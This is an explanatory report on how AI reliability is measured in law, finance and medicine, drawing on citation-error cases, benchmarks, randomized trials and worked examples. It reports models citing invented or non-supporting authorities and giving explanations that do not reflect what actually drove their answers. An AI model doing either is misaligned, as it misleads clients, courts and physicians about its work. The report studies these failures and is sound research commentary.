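Court cases show what can go wrong, but to estimate how often it does, researchers have to ask many systems the same questions and check every answer.

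The best-known study is a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues on commercial research tools. Some of these tools had been advertised as free of hallucinations because they use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a legal database and passes the results to the model. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The versions tested are now old, and current ones may do much better. But Howe's brief came from a tool of this general kind, and its errors are the sort one would expect from a system that has access to real cases but misreports them.

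The Colombian benchmark of October 2026 allows a closer look. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions from ten areas of law to 15 models. On the multiple-choice questions the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. On the 737 questions that called for a written answer, no model scored above 0.451 for correctness, on a scale where 1 means full agreement with an expert's answer. (This is a measure of overlap, so it doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right.)

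The models nearly always addressed the question, with average relevance scores between 0.73 and 0.82. But across 11,055 written answers, the correlation between relevance and correctness was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A client who judged an answer by how directly it addressed their problem would learn almost nothing about whether it was correct.

Manrique and colleagues also used a model to classify 5,140 citations of numbered laws and rulings. It classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as citing a real law or ruling that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as citing one that did not exist. About 97% of the faulty citations would therefore have passed a check that the source exists. Deleting every invented citation would have raised the share of correct citations only from 53.2% to 54.1%.

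These percentages may not apply to current legal work because the models had no internet access, which made it especially hard to recall the exact article of a recent statute, and several were weak or old even in October 2026. The strongest, GPT-5.4, cited correctly 90.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 also did the classifying, although human reviewers found it harsher on its own answers than on others'. It was harsher than the reviewers overall, rating 8.8% of a sample of answers useful to a practising lawyer, compared with their 41.8%. However, the model and the reviewers agreed 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a bad citation. The gap between invented and misused sources is so wide that it would probably remain even if the exact figures were quite wrong.

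As with the radiology questions described earlier, asking several models helps little. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best model alone.

### Comparisons with lawyers and trials with law students

AI does better in some direct comparisons with humans. Manrique and colleagues cite a blinded study in which sixteen US law professors preferred models' short answers to those of human peers. The evaluation company Vals AI had earlier compared five legal AI tools with independent lawyers on seven tasks. The tools showed both strengths and weaknesses, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

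Models also do well on short exercises in legal reasoning. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 88.56%, on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, and Claude Fable 5.1 was just behind it. On longer assignments, models usually miss at least one requirement. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* reports results from November on 120 tasks by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI. An agent works through a folder of files and produces documents, which two AI models grade against a list of criteria. A task counts as passed only if every criterion is met. The best agent, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, whose predecessor was near the top on the short exercises, passed 5%.

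The two figures for Gemini 4 Argon are more consistent than they look. At 96.3% per criterion, a task with 35 independent criteria would pass about 27% of the time. Whether the remaining 3.7% matters depends on which criteria the model misses. A partner can add a missing heading in a minute, but a missed deadline clause might lose the client the deal. Vals AI gives no score for lawyers on the same tasks, and many competent lawyers would probably miss at least one of 35 criteria too. Still, a partner who receives such a document knows that it probably contains at least one fault but doesn't know where.

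The 2026 paper *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* draws the same distinction between single tasks and whole assignments. It also cites evidence that courts dismiss complaints written with AI help more often than other complaints. This could happen even if the drafting is no worse, because if AI makes complaints easier to file, people will also file weaker ones that they would once have dropped.

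Randomized trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the AI, and their results are mostly encouraging. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which 127 law students did six realistic tasks, such as writing a research memo and a non-disclosure agreement. Some used Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources, and others used OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Vincent AI made the work 14% to 37% faster, and o1-preview made it 12% to 28% faster. Both improved quality on most tasks, by up to 28%.

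Vincent AI hallucinated least, but students produced better work with o1-preview. A firm that chose its software by counting fake citations would therefore have picked the tool that improved quality less. That choice might still have been right, because a judge may penalize a fake case much more severely than a grader, who takes off a few marks.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial in which reviewers who had help from a purpose-built assistant were both faster and more accurate. Courts give default judgments against people who never responded to a claim, often over a debt. The paper suggests that this may be the first trial on a legal task to show substantial gains in both speed and accuracy. In one earlier trial, GPT-4 saved 59 law students a lot of time with little change in quality. In another, highlighting the key passages of a complaint cut 206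 students' reading time by 30% without a measurable loss, but AI summaries alone did not help.

The default judgment trial is especially relevant because the debtor is absent, so no opponent will point out a flaw in the claim. It also shows a way to use AI that requires less trust, because the assistant highlights and cites passages so that the reviewer can look at the evidence more easily. But most of these trials tested students on short assignments, and none followed a client's case to its end.

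### Are citation errors the easy part?

Charlotin himself doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. He told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered, and that the issue is mostly technical. On this view, the long list of embarrassed lawyers comes from a temporary phase in which people used chatbots without connecting them to a legal database.

He is very likely correct about invented cases. Free Law Project's lookup service compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection, and an AI assistant can now use the same records while it writes. Matching quotations to their sources is no harder. Free Law Project is also building a free citator and testing it against a benchmark of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped create.

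Checking citations will not remove the harder errors. Hicks cites Harvey's research on AI-written briefs, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A database lookup cannot detect either fault, because neither makes anything in the brief false. The café owner's brief has the same problem. Harvey also found that some briefs relied on decisions that courts had set aside, which a citator should catch.

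Better citation checks may even make subtler errors harder to notice. An invented case is a useful warning that nobody has read the brief carefully. In *Farris*, missing quotations confirmed the judges' suspicions and led them to look at how Howe had described the two decisions. If every quotation had been genuine, the judges might still have caught the false account of *Washington*, since it was their own court's decision, but they would have had less reason to look. Firms should still run the checks, because an invented authority can do real damage, but they should read a brief just as carefully when the checker finds no problems.

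### Who finds the error, and when

In litigation, an opponent with a strong motive to find mistakes provides a safeguard that most professional work lacks. Opposing lawyers exposed the errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion and in *Leiske*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often catch fake cases and that judges sometimes do too.

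Opposing lawyers and judges can both fail to catch errors in AI-assisted filings. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after learning that both sides had used AI to argue it (Amir, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, 2026). If both sides use similar models, they may overlook the same precedent. Michael Wilner, a retired judge deciding disputed questions in a California case, initially believed the fake citations in one filing and "almost" put them into an order. The law firms had to pay $31,100 (Ars Technica, *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing*, 2025).

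Judges' own rulings have contained errors too. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law against diversity programmes. Three days later he withdrew and replaced the ruling, which had referred to parties and a state law that did not exist. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained made-up quotations. The Washington Times (2025) reported that neither judge had explained the errors at that point, but that experts thought they looked like AI hallucinations. Bloomberg Government later wrote that judges had fallen for hallucinations themselves, and that a senator had criticised two of them over faulty rulings.

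An error does more harm the later someone finds it. Howe could have looked up three quotations in a few minutes before filing. Because the judges found the errors afterwards, the court had to investigate and Farris had to start his appeal again. A mistaken ruling can bind people who had no part in the mistake until the judge withdraws the ruling or a higher court corrects it.

Outside court, often nobody checks legal work. Both sides to a contract may be happy with a clause until they fall out years later, and legal advice may never be tested. Suppose the café owner's lawyer had asked the model for a letter of advice instead of a brief, and the letter cited *Marsh* accurately, called the case uncertain and recommended paying the landlord. The owner would pay two years' rent and never learn that, because the landlord had taken back the keys, they owed nothing.

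## Financial work and the limits of figures that reconcile

Financial work should be easier to check than legal work because much of it consists of numbers. Accountants reconcile two separate records of the same thing, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement, by comparing them and explaining every difference. A program can do much of this. It can also add up a balance sheet, compare a figure with the company filing it came from, or calculate a tax under fixed rules.

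Other financial claims can't be checked against a known answer when someone has to act on them. These include claims about how fast a company will grow, whether an investment suits a particular client and whether a borrower will repay. Many financial documents mix such claims with figures that a program can check, and a reader who finds that the figures add up may trust the other claims too much.

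### A valuation with no wrong formula

Suppose an investor can buy a company for $250 million. The company should produce $10 million in cash next year, and the investor wants a return of 9% a year. If the cash grows at a constant rate forever, the company is worth

V = C / (r − g)

Here C is next year's cash, r is the required return and g is the growth rate. An AI model builds the spreadsheet, assumes 6% growth because the company grew that fast over the past three years, and recommends buying.

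| Growth assumed | Calculation | Value | Decision at $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 / 0.07 | $143 million | Don't buy |
| 4% | 10 / 0.05 | $200 million | Don't buy |
| 6% | 10 / 0.03 | $333 million | Buy |
| 8% | 10 / 0.01 | $1,000 million | Buy |

Every formula in the spreadsheet is right, but the $333 million valuation is useless because it assumes the company will grow at 6% forever. If the economy grows at 4%, the company would eventually be larger than the economy. A program could reject growth rates above 4%, but it could not choose between 2% and 4%, which are both plausible and give valuations $57 million apart.

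Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents can build financial spreadsheets that would take an expert at least five hours. Claude Fable 5.1 came first overall in the October results, but when it built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks and only 64% of the value checks. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong number. Valuations like the one above were among the weakest categories for nearly every model, because they are long chains of calculations in which one error affects everything after it.

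The benchmark can detect a wrong value because an expert has already built a reference workbook. An investor has no such workbook, and two experts might assume different growth rates. Other tests check less. Tracelight (2026), which sells a spreadsheet agent, scores formulas in the cells an agent has to fill, and acknowledges that its headline score doesn't penalise damage to the rest of the workbook.

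### Turning tax rules into programs

Income tax is probably the best case for premise 2 in finance, because the government publishes the rules and a return normally has one correct answer. In 2025, for example, most US taxpayers can deduct up to $40,000 in state and local taxes. That cap falls by 30% of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000, so someone with an income of $550,000 can deduct at most $25,000.

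*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 51 fairly simple federal returns, giving them all the information they needed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the lines right but only 32% of the returns, often because a single mistake made later lines wrong. Some mistakes were tiny. For a taxable income of $26,000, one model correctly calculated a tax of $2,789 from the tax brackets, but the official instructions require anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 to use a table, which gives $2,792.

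In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues repeated the test in *Law And Order* with newer models and the rules for 2025. Working directly from the taxpayer's information, GPT-6 got 38% of returns right, or 66% if it could search the web. Han and colleagues then had GPT-6 translate the tax forms and their instructions into a program, run the program on a separate set of practice returns and fix the errors. The finished program got every test return right. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 64% to 95% with the same method.

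(Judging by the percentages, Han and colleagues scored the models on 50 returns when they worked directly and on 40 when they wrote programs. Even if GPT-6 had got all ten of the missing returns wrong, leaving them out would raise its 66% only to 82.5%.)

This is strong evidence for relying on a model to write a program. A program applies the same rule every time, and a programmer can find a faulty line and correct it for good, so tax firms should probably have a model write the calculator instead of doing the calculation itself. The main benefit seems to come from writing and testing a program, rather than from Han and colleagues' own repair method. That method, which corrects one cell of the form at a time, beat ordinary debugging for only one of seven models. They also note that agreement on a finite set of returns does not prove that a program is right for every taxpayer.

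Both tests supply all the facts, but real clients leave things out. In Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab*, an agent gets part of the information for a tax return and must ask a simulated taxpayer for the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 got the return's final result right most often, in 81.8% of 55 invented cases, but no model got every key field right in more than 64.0% of them. So in at least 17.8% of cases, Fable 5.1 got the final result right but a key field wrong. A client who checked only the refund would miss these errors, and some of them, such as a wrong loss carried into the next year, can cost money later.

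Companies also pay tax advisers to determine which rules apply. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests models on 193 research questions, mostly about corporate tax. In September the best score was 88% for calculations and 71% for disputes and precedents. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, 77.6% with partial credit, but met every requirement on only 49.2% of the questions. On one question about state tax credits, 12 of 18 models scored zero, and 11 of those 12 missed the same rule about partners who receive credits from several businesses. A firm that checked one model's answer against another's could easily have missed the rule too.

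### Books that balance and are still wrong

Suppose a software company sells one-year subscriptions for $24,000, paid in advance. The company earns $2,000 of that each month as it provides the service, but the model that keeps its books records the whole $24,000 as revenue on the day it arrives. The cash in the ledger still matches the bank statement, so reconciling the two doesn't reveal the error.

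If one customer signs up at the start of each month and the model repeats its January mistake, the total overstatement of revenue after m months is

24,000m − 2,000 × m(m + 1)/2

The books overstate revenue by $22,000 at the end of January, $102,000 at the end of June and $132,000 at the end of December. By then they show revenue of $288,000, although the company has earned only $156,000. A manager who relied on the books might hire people the company cannot afford.

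A benchmark of separate bookkeeping questions would count this as one type of mistake without showing how the amounts build up. AccountingBench, which Penrose Labs released in the summer of 2025, is more realistic. It requires models to close the books, or finalise a company's accounts for a period. According to the accounting firm GMA CPA, the test used a year of financial data from a real software company, and small errors in such work can compound over time. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes the outcome as a failure for the models. The models tested are now well over a year old, so the test's design is more useful today than its result.

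A test by DualEntry, an accounting software company, covers a wider range of tasks but does not follow one company's books through a year. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that DualEntry tested 19 models on 101 workflows, including classifying transactions and reconciling bank accounts, and that the best model was 77.3% accurate. DualEntry's co-founder argues that errors can spread through a company's reports unless a system validates the records. DualEntry has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the subscription example suggests it is right.

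A later article in Accounting Today argues that such benchmarks measure the wrong thing, since they test a model without the software that would normally surround it. The tax results support this objection, because GPT-6 went from 66% to 100% once it could write and test a program. But such software can only enforce the rules built into it. It would catch the subscription error if it required a service period for every sale, but not if it only compared the ledger with bank records.

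There is also good evidence that AI is already useful in ordinary accounting. Stanford GSB describes research based on a survey of 277 accountants and records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported more clients each week and finalised monthly statements 7.5 days faster than those using traditional methods. Firms and accountants presumably chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may reflect other differences between users and non-users. But the AI mostly took over repetitive jobs such as classifying transactions, which accountants can easily check against other records.

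Specialised tools also do well at reading loan documents. Columbia DAPLab's *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026) evaluates Solo, an agent that answers loan officers' questions. Solo scored 84.2 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing information, while the Claude 4.5 model it was built on scored 71.4 alone. An unreleased version of Solo scored 88.0, which the report calls comparable to human performance. Finding an applicant's income in a mortgage file is a different task from judging whether the applicant will still have it in five years.

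### Research questions with and without one answer

The best-known test of AI in investment research has become much harder since it began. Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues tested models on 537 expert-written questions in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), and even the best models struggled to exceed 50%. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4% on an updated version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026). Its successor has harder questions and stricter grading. Gemini 3.5 Flash led it in June with 57.9%, and the top score was 60.6% by the end of August, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026).

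The average hides large differences between tasks. In the June results on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), the best models scored above 70% on finding and summarising information in company filings. The best score was 23% for financial modelling and no higher for working out what buyers had paid for similar companies. Those tasks require many steps, and an answer with one essential figure wrong gets no credit.

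Every question in this benchmark is supposed to have a single correct answer. That makes grading easier, but real questions don't always have one. One question asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2025 or 2020. US insurers owe rebates when they spend too small a share of premiums on care. The model answered that Centene as a whole owed nothing, but that some of its local plans did pay rebates, including $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025, which an investor would probably want to know. It scored 60 because the grading list required a plain statement that Centene owed no rebate in either year.

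*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) uses more open questions, such as which American companies have exposure to robotics. Finance professionals wrote its 220 questions and the 11,543 criteria for grading the answers. Zhang and colleagues work for Samaya AI, whose own system came first with 56.0%. Claude Fable 5 was the best of the other models with 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues say current models have largely mastered extracting data from filings, which most earlier benchmarks test. But no system scored above 33% on finding investment ideas or above 39% on analysing whole industries and economies.

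Those low scores may partly reflect the grading. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts can give different but equally valid answers, and a model loses points if its answer matches the one not used for grading. Human analysts still seem to have an advantage. AllMind reports that in another test, Deep FinResearch Bench, professional analysts' reports averaged 2.84 on a four-point quality scale, while AI reports averaged 2.31.

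Zhang and colleagues left out questions that require a forecast, so that later events would not affect the results. This is sensible for a benchmark, but investors pay for research mainly to learn what will happen, and even a perfect score would not be evidence that a model can predict it.

### How long a track record takes

The obvious way to test investment advice is to see whether it makes money. Unfortunately, returns vary so much from year to year that it can take decades to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a strategy earns an average of m a year more than cash, and the volatility (standard deviation) of that excess return is s. After T years, the uncertainty in the average is about s/√T. The t-statistic divides the average by this uncertainty:

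t = m / (s/√T) = (m/s) × √T

The Sharpe ratio, m/s, is a strategy's average annual return above cash divided by its annual volatility. Researchers often want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. A strategy that beats cash by 5% a year with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, so it needs (2/0.5)² = 16 years of returns to reach that threshold. With a ratio of 1, it would need four years. Using daily returns does not reduce the number of years needed, because the average return over a day is tiny compared with the daily noise.

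Even after 16 years, a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is 0.5 has only about a 50% chance of a t-statistic above 2. A worthless strategy has about a 2.5% chance of passing that threshold, so if a bank tries 20 independent worthless strategies, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). Developers also replace their models every few months, so hardly any model will ever have a long record of its own.

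Testing a model on past markets avoids the wait for results, but a language model's training data may include what happened next. When tested on 2020 markets, the model could recommend buying a share because that data describes how the price rose in 2021. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about older finance benchmarks, where a model can reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out.

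Researchers can learn faster from company results because thousands of companies publish them each quarter and share prices react almost immediately. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, found that AI-based optimisation could explain price movements more efficiently than older machine-learning methods. The optimisation also produced rules that people can read. This is promising evidence of skill in interpreting company news, but an investor also has to act before the price moves, pay trading costs and compete with others who use the same models.

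Fraud detection gives much quicker feedback. When a bank blocks a suspicious card payment, the customer can often confirm within minutes whether it was genuine. If the bank follows up 1,000 blocked payments and finds that 200 were fraudulent, it could learn within a day that about 20% of its alerts are correct, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Fraud that the system misses comes to light when customers dispute payments, often within weeks. Criminals change their methods, so the bank must keep measuring, but it can usually notice a decline before the losses become very large.

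Lending falls between these two cases. A bank learns over months or years whether its borrowers repay, and a recession can make good decisions look bad. As with the bakery, the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects a whole type of business could still have a perfect record on the loans it approves.

### When an accurate answer does harm

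Suppose a retired woman who will need her savings in two years to pay for care asks a model where to invest them. It recommends a share fund and correctly reports the fund's fees, ten-year return and past volatility. But shares can fall by 30% in a year, and she would not have time to wait for a recovery. The advice is unsuitable because of her circumstances, which do not appear in the fund's documents.

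For this reason, auditors should probably consider how much damage a financial agent could do before they consider how often it is right. For example, one agent might pay invoices correctly 99.9% of the time and be able to send any amount to any account. Another might be right 98% of the time but able to pay only known suppliers, up to $5,000 per invoice. Over 10,000 invoices, the first would make about 10 errors and the second about 200. But a single error by the first agent could empty the company's account, while the second agent's errors would total at most about $1 million, most of which the company could probably recover from suppliers it knows.

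*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested for a different risk, that models will comply with requests that would break professional codes of conduct. Its 2,635 requests include 911 about finance, based on the code of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. One asks how to hide losses from clients without violating reporting laws. A technically accurate answer would be worse than a mistaken one. Strong general models met basic expectations, but models specialised for a professional field often failed, so training for expertise doesn't guarantee professional conduct. However, the test contains only improper requests, so a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

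### Why financial errors seldom become public

Losses caused by AI errors in finance are less well documented publicly than fake citations in court. One of the clearer official cases is a $2.5 million settlement that the Massachusetts attorney general announced in July 2025 with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models to assess applications. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to guard against unfair outcomes for Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The complaint was about who got loans and on what terms, not about arithmetic errors.

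In October 2025 Deloitte Australia, an accounting firm, agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report on the welfare system. Deloitte had prepared the report with some help from an AI model, and it cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic noticed the false references, which any reader could have looked up. Few readers could have tested a wrong growth rate in a spreadsheet that Deloitte had not published.

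That difference probably explains much of the gap between the two records. Unlike most court filings, a company's ledger and an investor's valuation are private, and no opponent checks them for mistakes. Often everyone who sees them wants the deal to go ahead. A firm that finds an error in last month's accounts can usually correct it in this month's without telling anyone outside. Tax authorities examine only a fraction of returns, sometimes years later, and a client who overpaid may never find out.

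Poor judgments are even harder to detect because they look like bad luck. If the investor in the earlier example pays $250 million for a company worth $200 million, a recession or a new competitor may well get the blame when returns disappoint. If interest rates fall and company prices rise, the investor may even make a profit and will have no reason to question the 6%.

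## Medical care and the limits of a correct diagnosis

Physicians often find out whether a diagnosis was right. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a lump is cancer. Researchers can therefore test AI on hard medical judgments more directly than on hard financial ones, and some of the best evidence that models can outperform professionals comes from medicine. But patients go to a doctor to get better, and a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that they will.

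Suppose a 70-year-old man is always tired, and a blood test shows that he lacks iron. A model could be right about his case in four ways, and each needs different evidence.

| What the model gets right | In this case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The exam answer | An exam question describes such a man, and the key says bowel cancer | An answer key |
| The diagnosis of a real patient | This man has a bleeding stomach ulcer, caused by the painkillers he takes for his knee | A further test, such as a camera examination of the stomach, or the later course of the illness |
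| The recommended action | He should stop the painkillers, take a drug that reduces stomach acid and have a test for the bacteria that cause ulcers | Physicians' judgment of what the model recommended and what it left out |
| The effect on his health | The bleeding stops and he regains his strength | A comparison with similar patients who received different advice |

Success in one row doesn't ensure success in the next. The man might follow good advice for a week and then go back to the painkillers because his knee hurts. His ulcer might also heal despite bad advice.

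### Microsoft's simulated patients

The most impressive results so far are in diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

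*SDBench*, a public benchmark from Nori, Daswani and colleagues, is much closer to medical practice than an exam is. Each case begins with two or three sentences, for example that a man in Argentina has a fever, low oxygen and cloudy patches on his lungs. The diagnostician, human or machine, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. If the diagnostician orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper generates a realistic result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

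Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, and 4 means a detail is missing but treatment would be largely the same. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests.

MAI-DxO makes an existing language model play five doctors in turn. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks for mistakes such as invalid test names.

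字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit, and it ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail about how well the simulation works. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found that none gave away the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the scoring model on only five, four of which it had marked too harshly. The researchers kept the 56 newest cases hidden until they had finished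 designing the system, which then did about as well on these as on the others. Most of the 56 had appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorizing the cases probably doesn't explain the results.

### What the simulation leaves out

Every patient in the journal's cases is ill, and usually with something unusual. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives, the diseases a system finds in people who don't have them. These matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose 1% of the tired patients at a clinic have a serious disease, and a system finds 90% of those but also suspects it in 5% of the others. The chance that a patient it flags really has the disease is

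(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%

This system would score 90% on a benchmark where every patient is ill, but at the clinic, about 50 of every 1,000 tired patients would have scans or biopsies for a disease they don't have.

The emergency cases partly address this problem because they come from ordinary hospital records. MAI-DxO's lead over physicians is smaller on these cases but still large, at 33 percentage points instead of 47.

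The comparison also favours the machine in some ways. The physicians in the earlier version were generalists who would normally refer such patients to specialists. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case, and no real patient depended on their answers. The best of them got only 41% of cases right. EconoTimes notes that the *Science* study didn't include teams of specialists either. But the comparison is still relevant to the many patients who see a generalist first, some of whom never reach a specialist.

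A real patient is also harder to question than a gatekeeper. In one simulated case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. A direct question from MAI-DxO revealed this and led to the right diagnosis at a cost of $795, while OpenAI's o3 model on its own reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. A real patient might have denied it, and others forget what they took or don't think to mention it. The gatekeeper avoids these difficulties because it answers from a complete file in clinical language.

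Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. This comparison would provide evidence about the second row of the table. Only a study in which the system's advice affects care could show whether patients end up healthier.

### Right answers and doubtful reasons

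A physician who consults a model usually gets an explanation along with the answer. The explanation is a useful check only if it names the facts that determined the answer, a property researchers call causal faithfulness.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested it on 150 questions from the US medical licensing exam and six models. Each model answered a question and cited five clinical concepts as its reasons. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted that concept as a cause of the answer:

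faithfulness = concepts whose removal changes the answer / concepts cited

One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and predicted low levels of a hormone that controls calcium. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features but changed when they removed the heart defect. Three of the five concepts passed this test, for a score of 0.6.

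The average score was only 0.233, and it was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach a correct answer by a shortcut and then add plausible medical reasons.

A less worrying explanation is that good diagnoses often rest on more evidence than they need. Suppose a physician diagnoses a disease whenever at least three of its five signs are present, and a patient has all five. Removing any one sign leaves four, so the diagnosis never changes and the physician scores 0, despite having used every sign. But a model that is guessing may change its answer after almost any edit and get a high score.

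The study's other results fit this explanation well. Scores were lowest on easy questions, where the clues probably overlap most, and on questions that a model answered the same way every time. MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. The test also has problems. Two of the three concepts that passed in the newborn's case, DiGeorge syndrome and the hormone deficiency, are the model's conclusions rather than the baby's symptoms, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed.

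The study is therefore weak evidence that models get the right answer for the wrong reasons, but better evidence that their explanations are unstable. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, and a single model often cited different concepts from one run to the next. Some of this variation must be different wording for the same concept. Still, a physician persuaded by two models' agreement should know that their reasons may be quite different.

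A companion study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), asked the same models to find the smallest realistic change to a case that would make another answer correct. One question asks for the first dose of heparin, a drug against blood clots, for a man who weighs 50 kg. The dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5, or 1,500 units. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, doubled his weight, which correctly gives 3,000 units. In another case, GPT-4o-mini changed only the sex of a patient with bowel disease, from male to female, which left the answer the same.

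In 900 attempts, the models succeeded only 25.3% of the time at changing a question slightly so that a different option became correct. MedGemma did best with 63.3%, well below its 87.1% accuracy on the original questions. This suggests that choosing an answer is easier for the models than understanding what it depends on. But the target was always the first different option, and sometimes no small change could make that option correct.

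Purkayastha and colleagues also added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to the start of each question, and 20.3% of the answers changed. Race and sex may not have caused all of these changes, because the sentence also gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the question didn't open with an age, even before a case about a newborn, and models sometimes change their answers between identical runs. No clinician reviewed the results of either test. Most of the models were small, so these studies are weak evidence about the strongest models available now.

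### What an exam score measures

A doctor's first list of possible diseases may omit the right one, whereas an exam always includes the right answer among its options. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 models respond when the right answer is missing, by taking questions from three medical benchmarks and replacing the correct option with "None of the above".

Every model did much worse. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and a wrong diagnosis the other half. It chose that option only 25% of the time when it was reworded as "I don't know", and 20% when it was reworded as "I need assistance". Guo and colleagues call the gap between finding the right answer and rejecting wrong ones a "humility deficit". In several model families, this gap was larger for bigger models, mostly because their accuracy improved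 more than their caution.

More wrong options also lowered accuracy. Asking GPT-5.2 to write out its reasoning first reduced its accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points when there were three wrong options.

These results may exaggerate the danger, since models were trained on many exams in which one of the listed diagnoses is right. A patient who describes symptoms in their own words doesn't offer a list of wrong answers. But physicians sometimes ask which of two diseases a patient has, both of which may be wrong. GPT-5.2 is also about a year old, and newer models may be more cautious.

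*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a study from November 2026, tested 14 newer models on 3,076 questions. On the US licensing questions, the best model scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. When the study removed the answer options from three of the four question sets, the average score of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models, which Google trained specially for medicine, had the two largest drops.

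Part of that fall is probably an artefact of the grading. Without the options, a question such as "which of the following is the most appropriate next step?" can have several good answers, but the grader accepted only the one in the key. The fall still shows how much an exam score depends on recognising the right option. MAI-DxO never sees a list of answers, so its results don't have this weakness.

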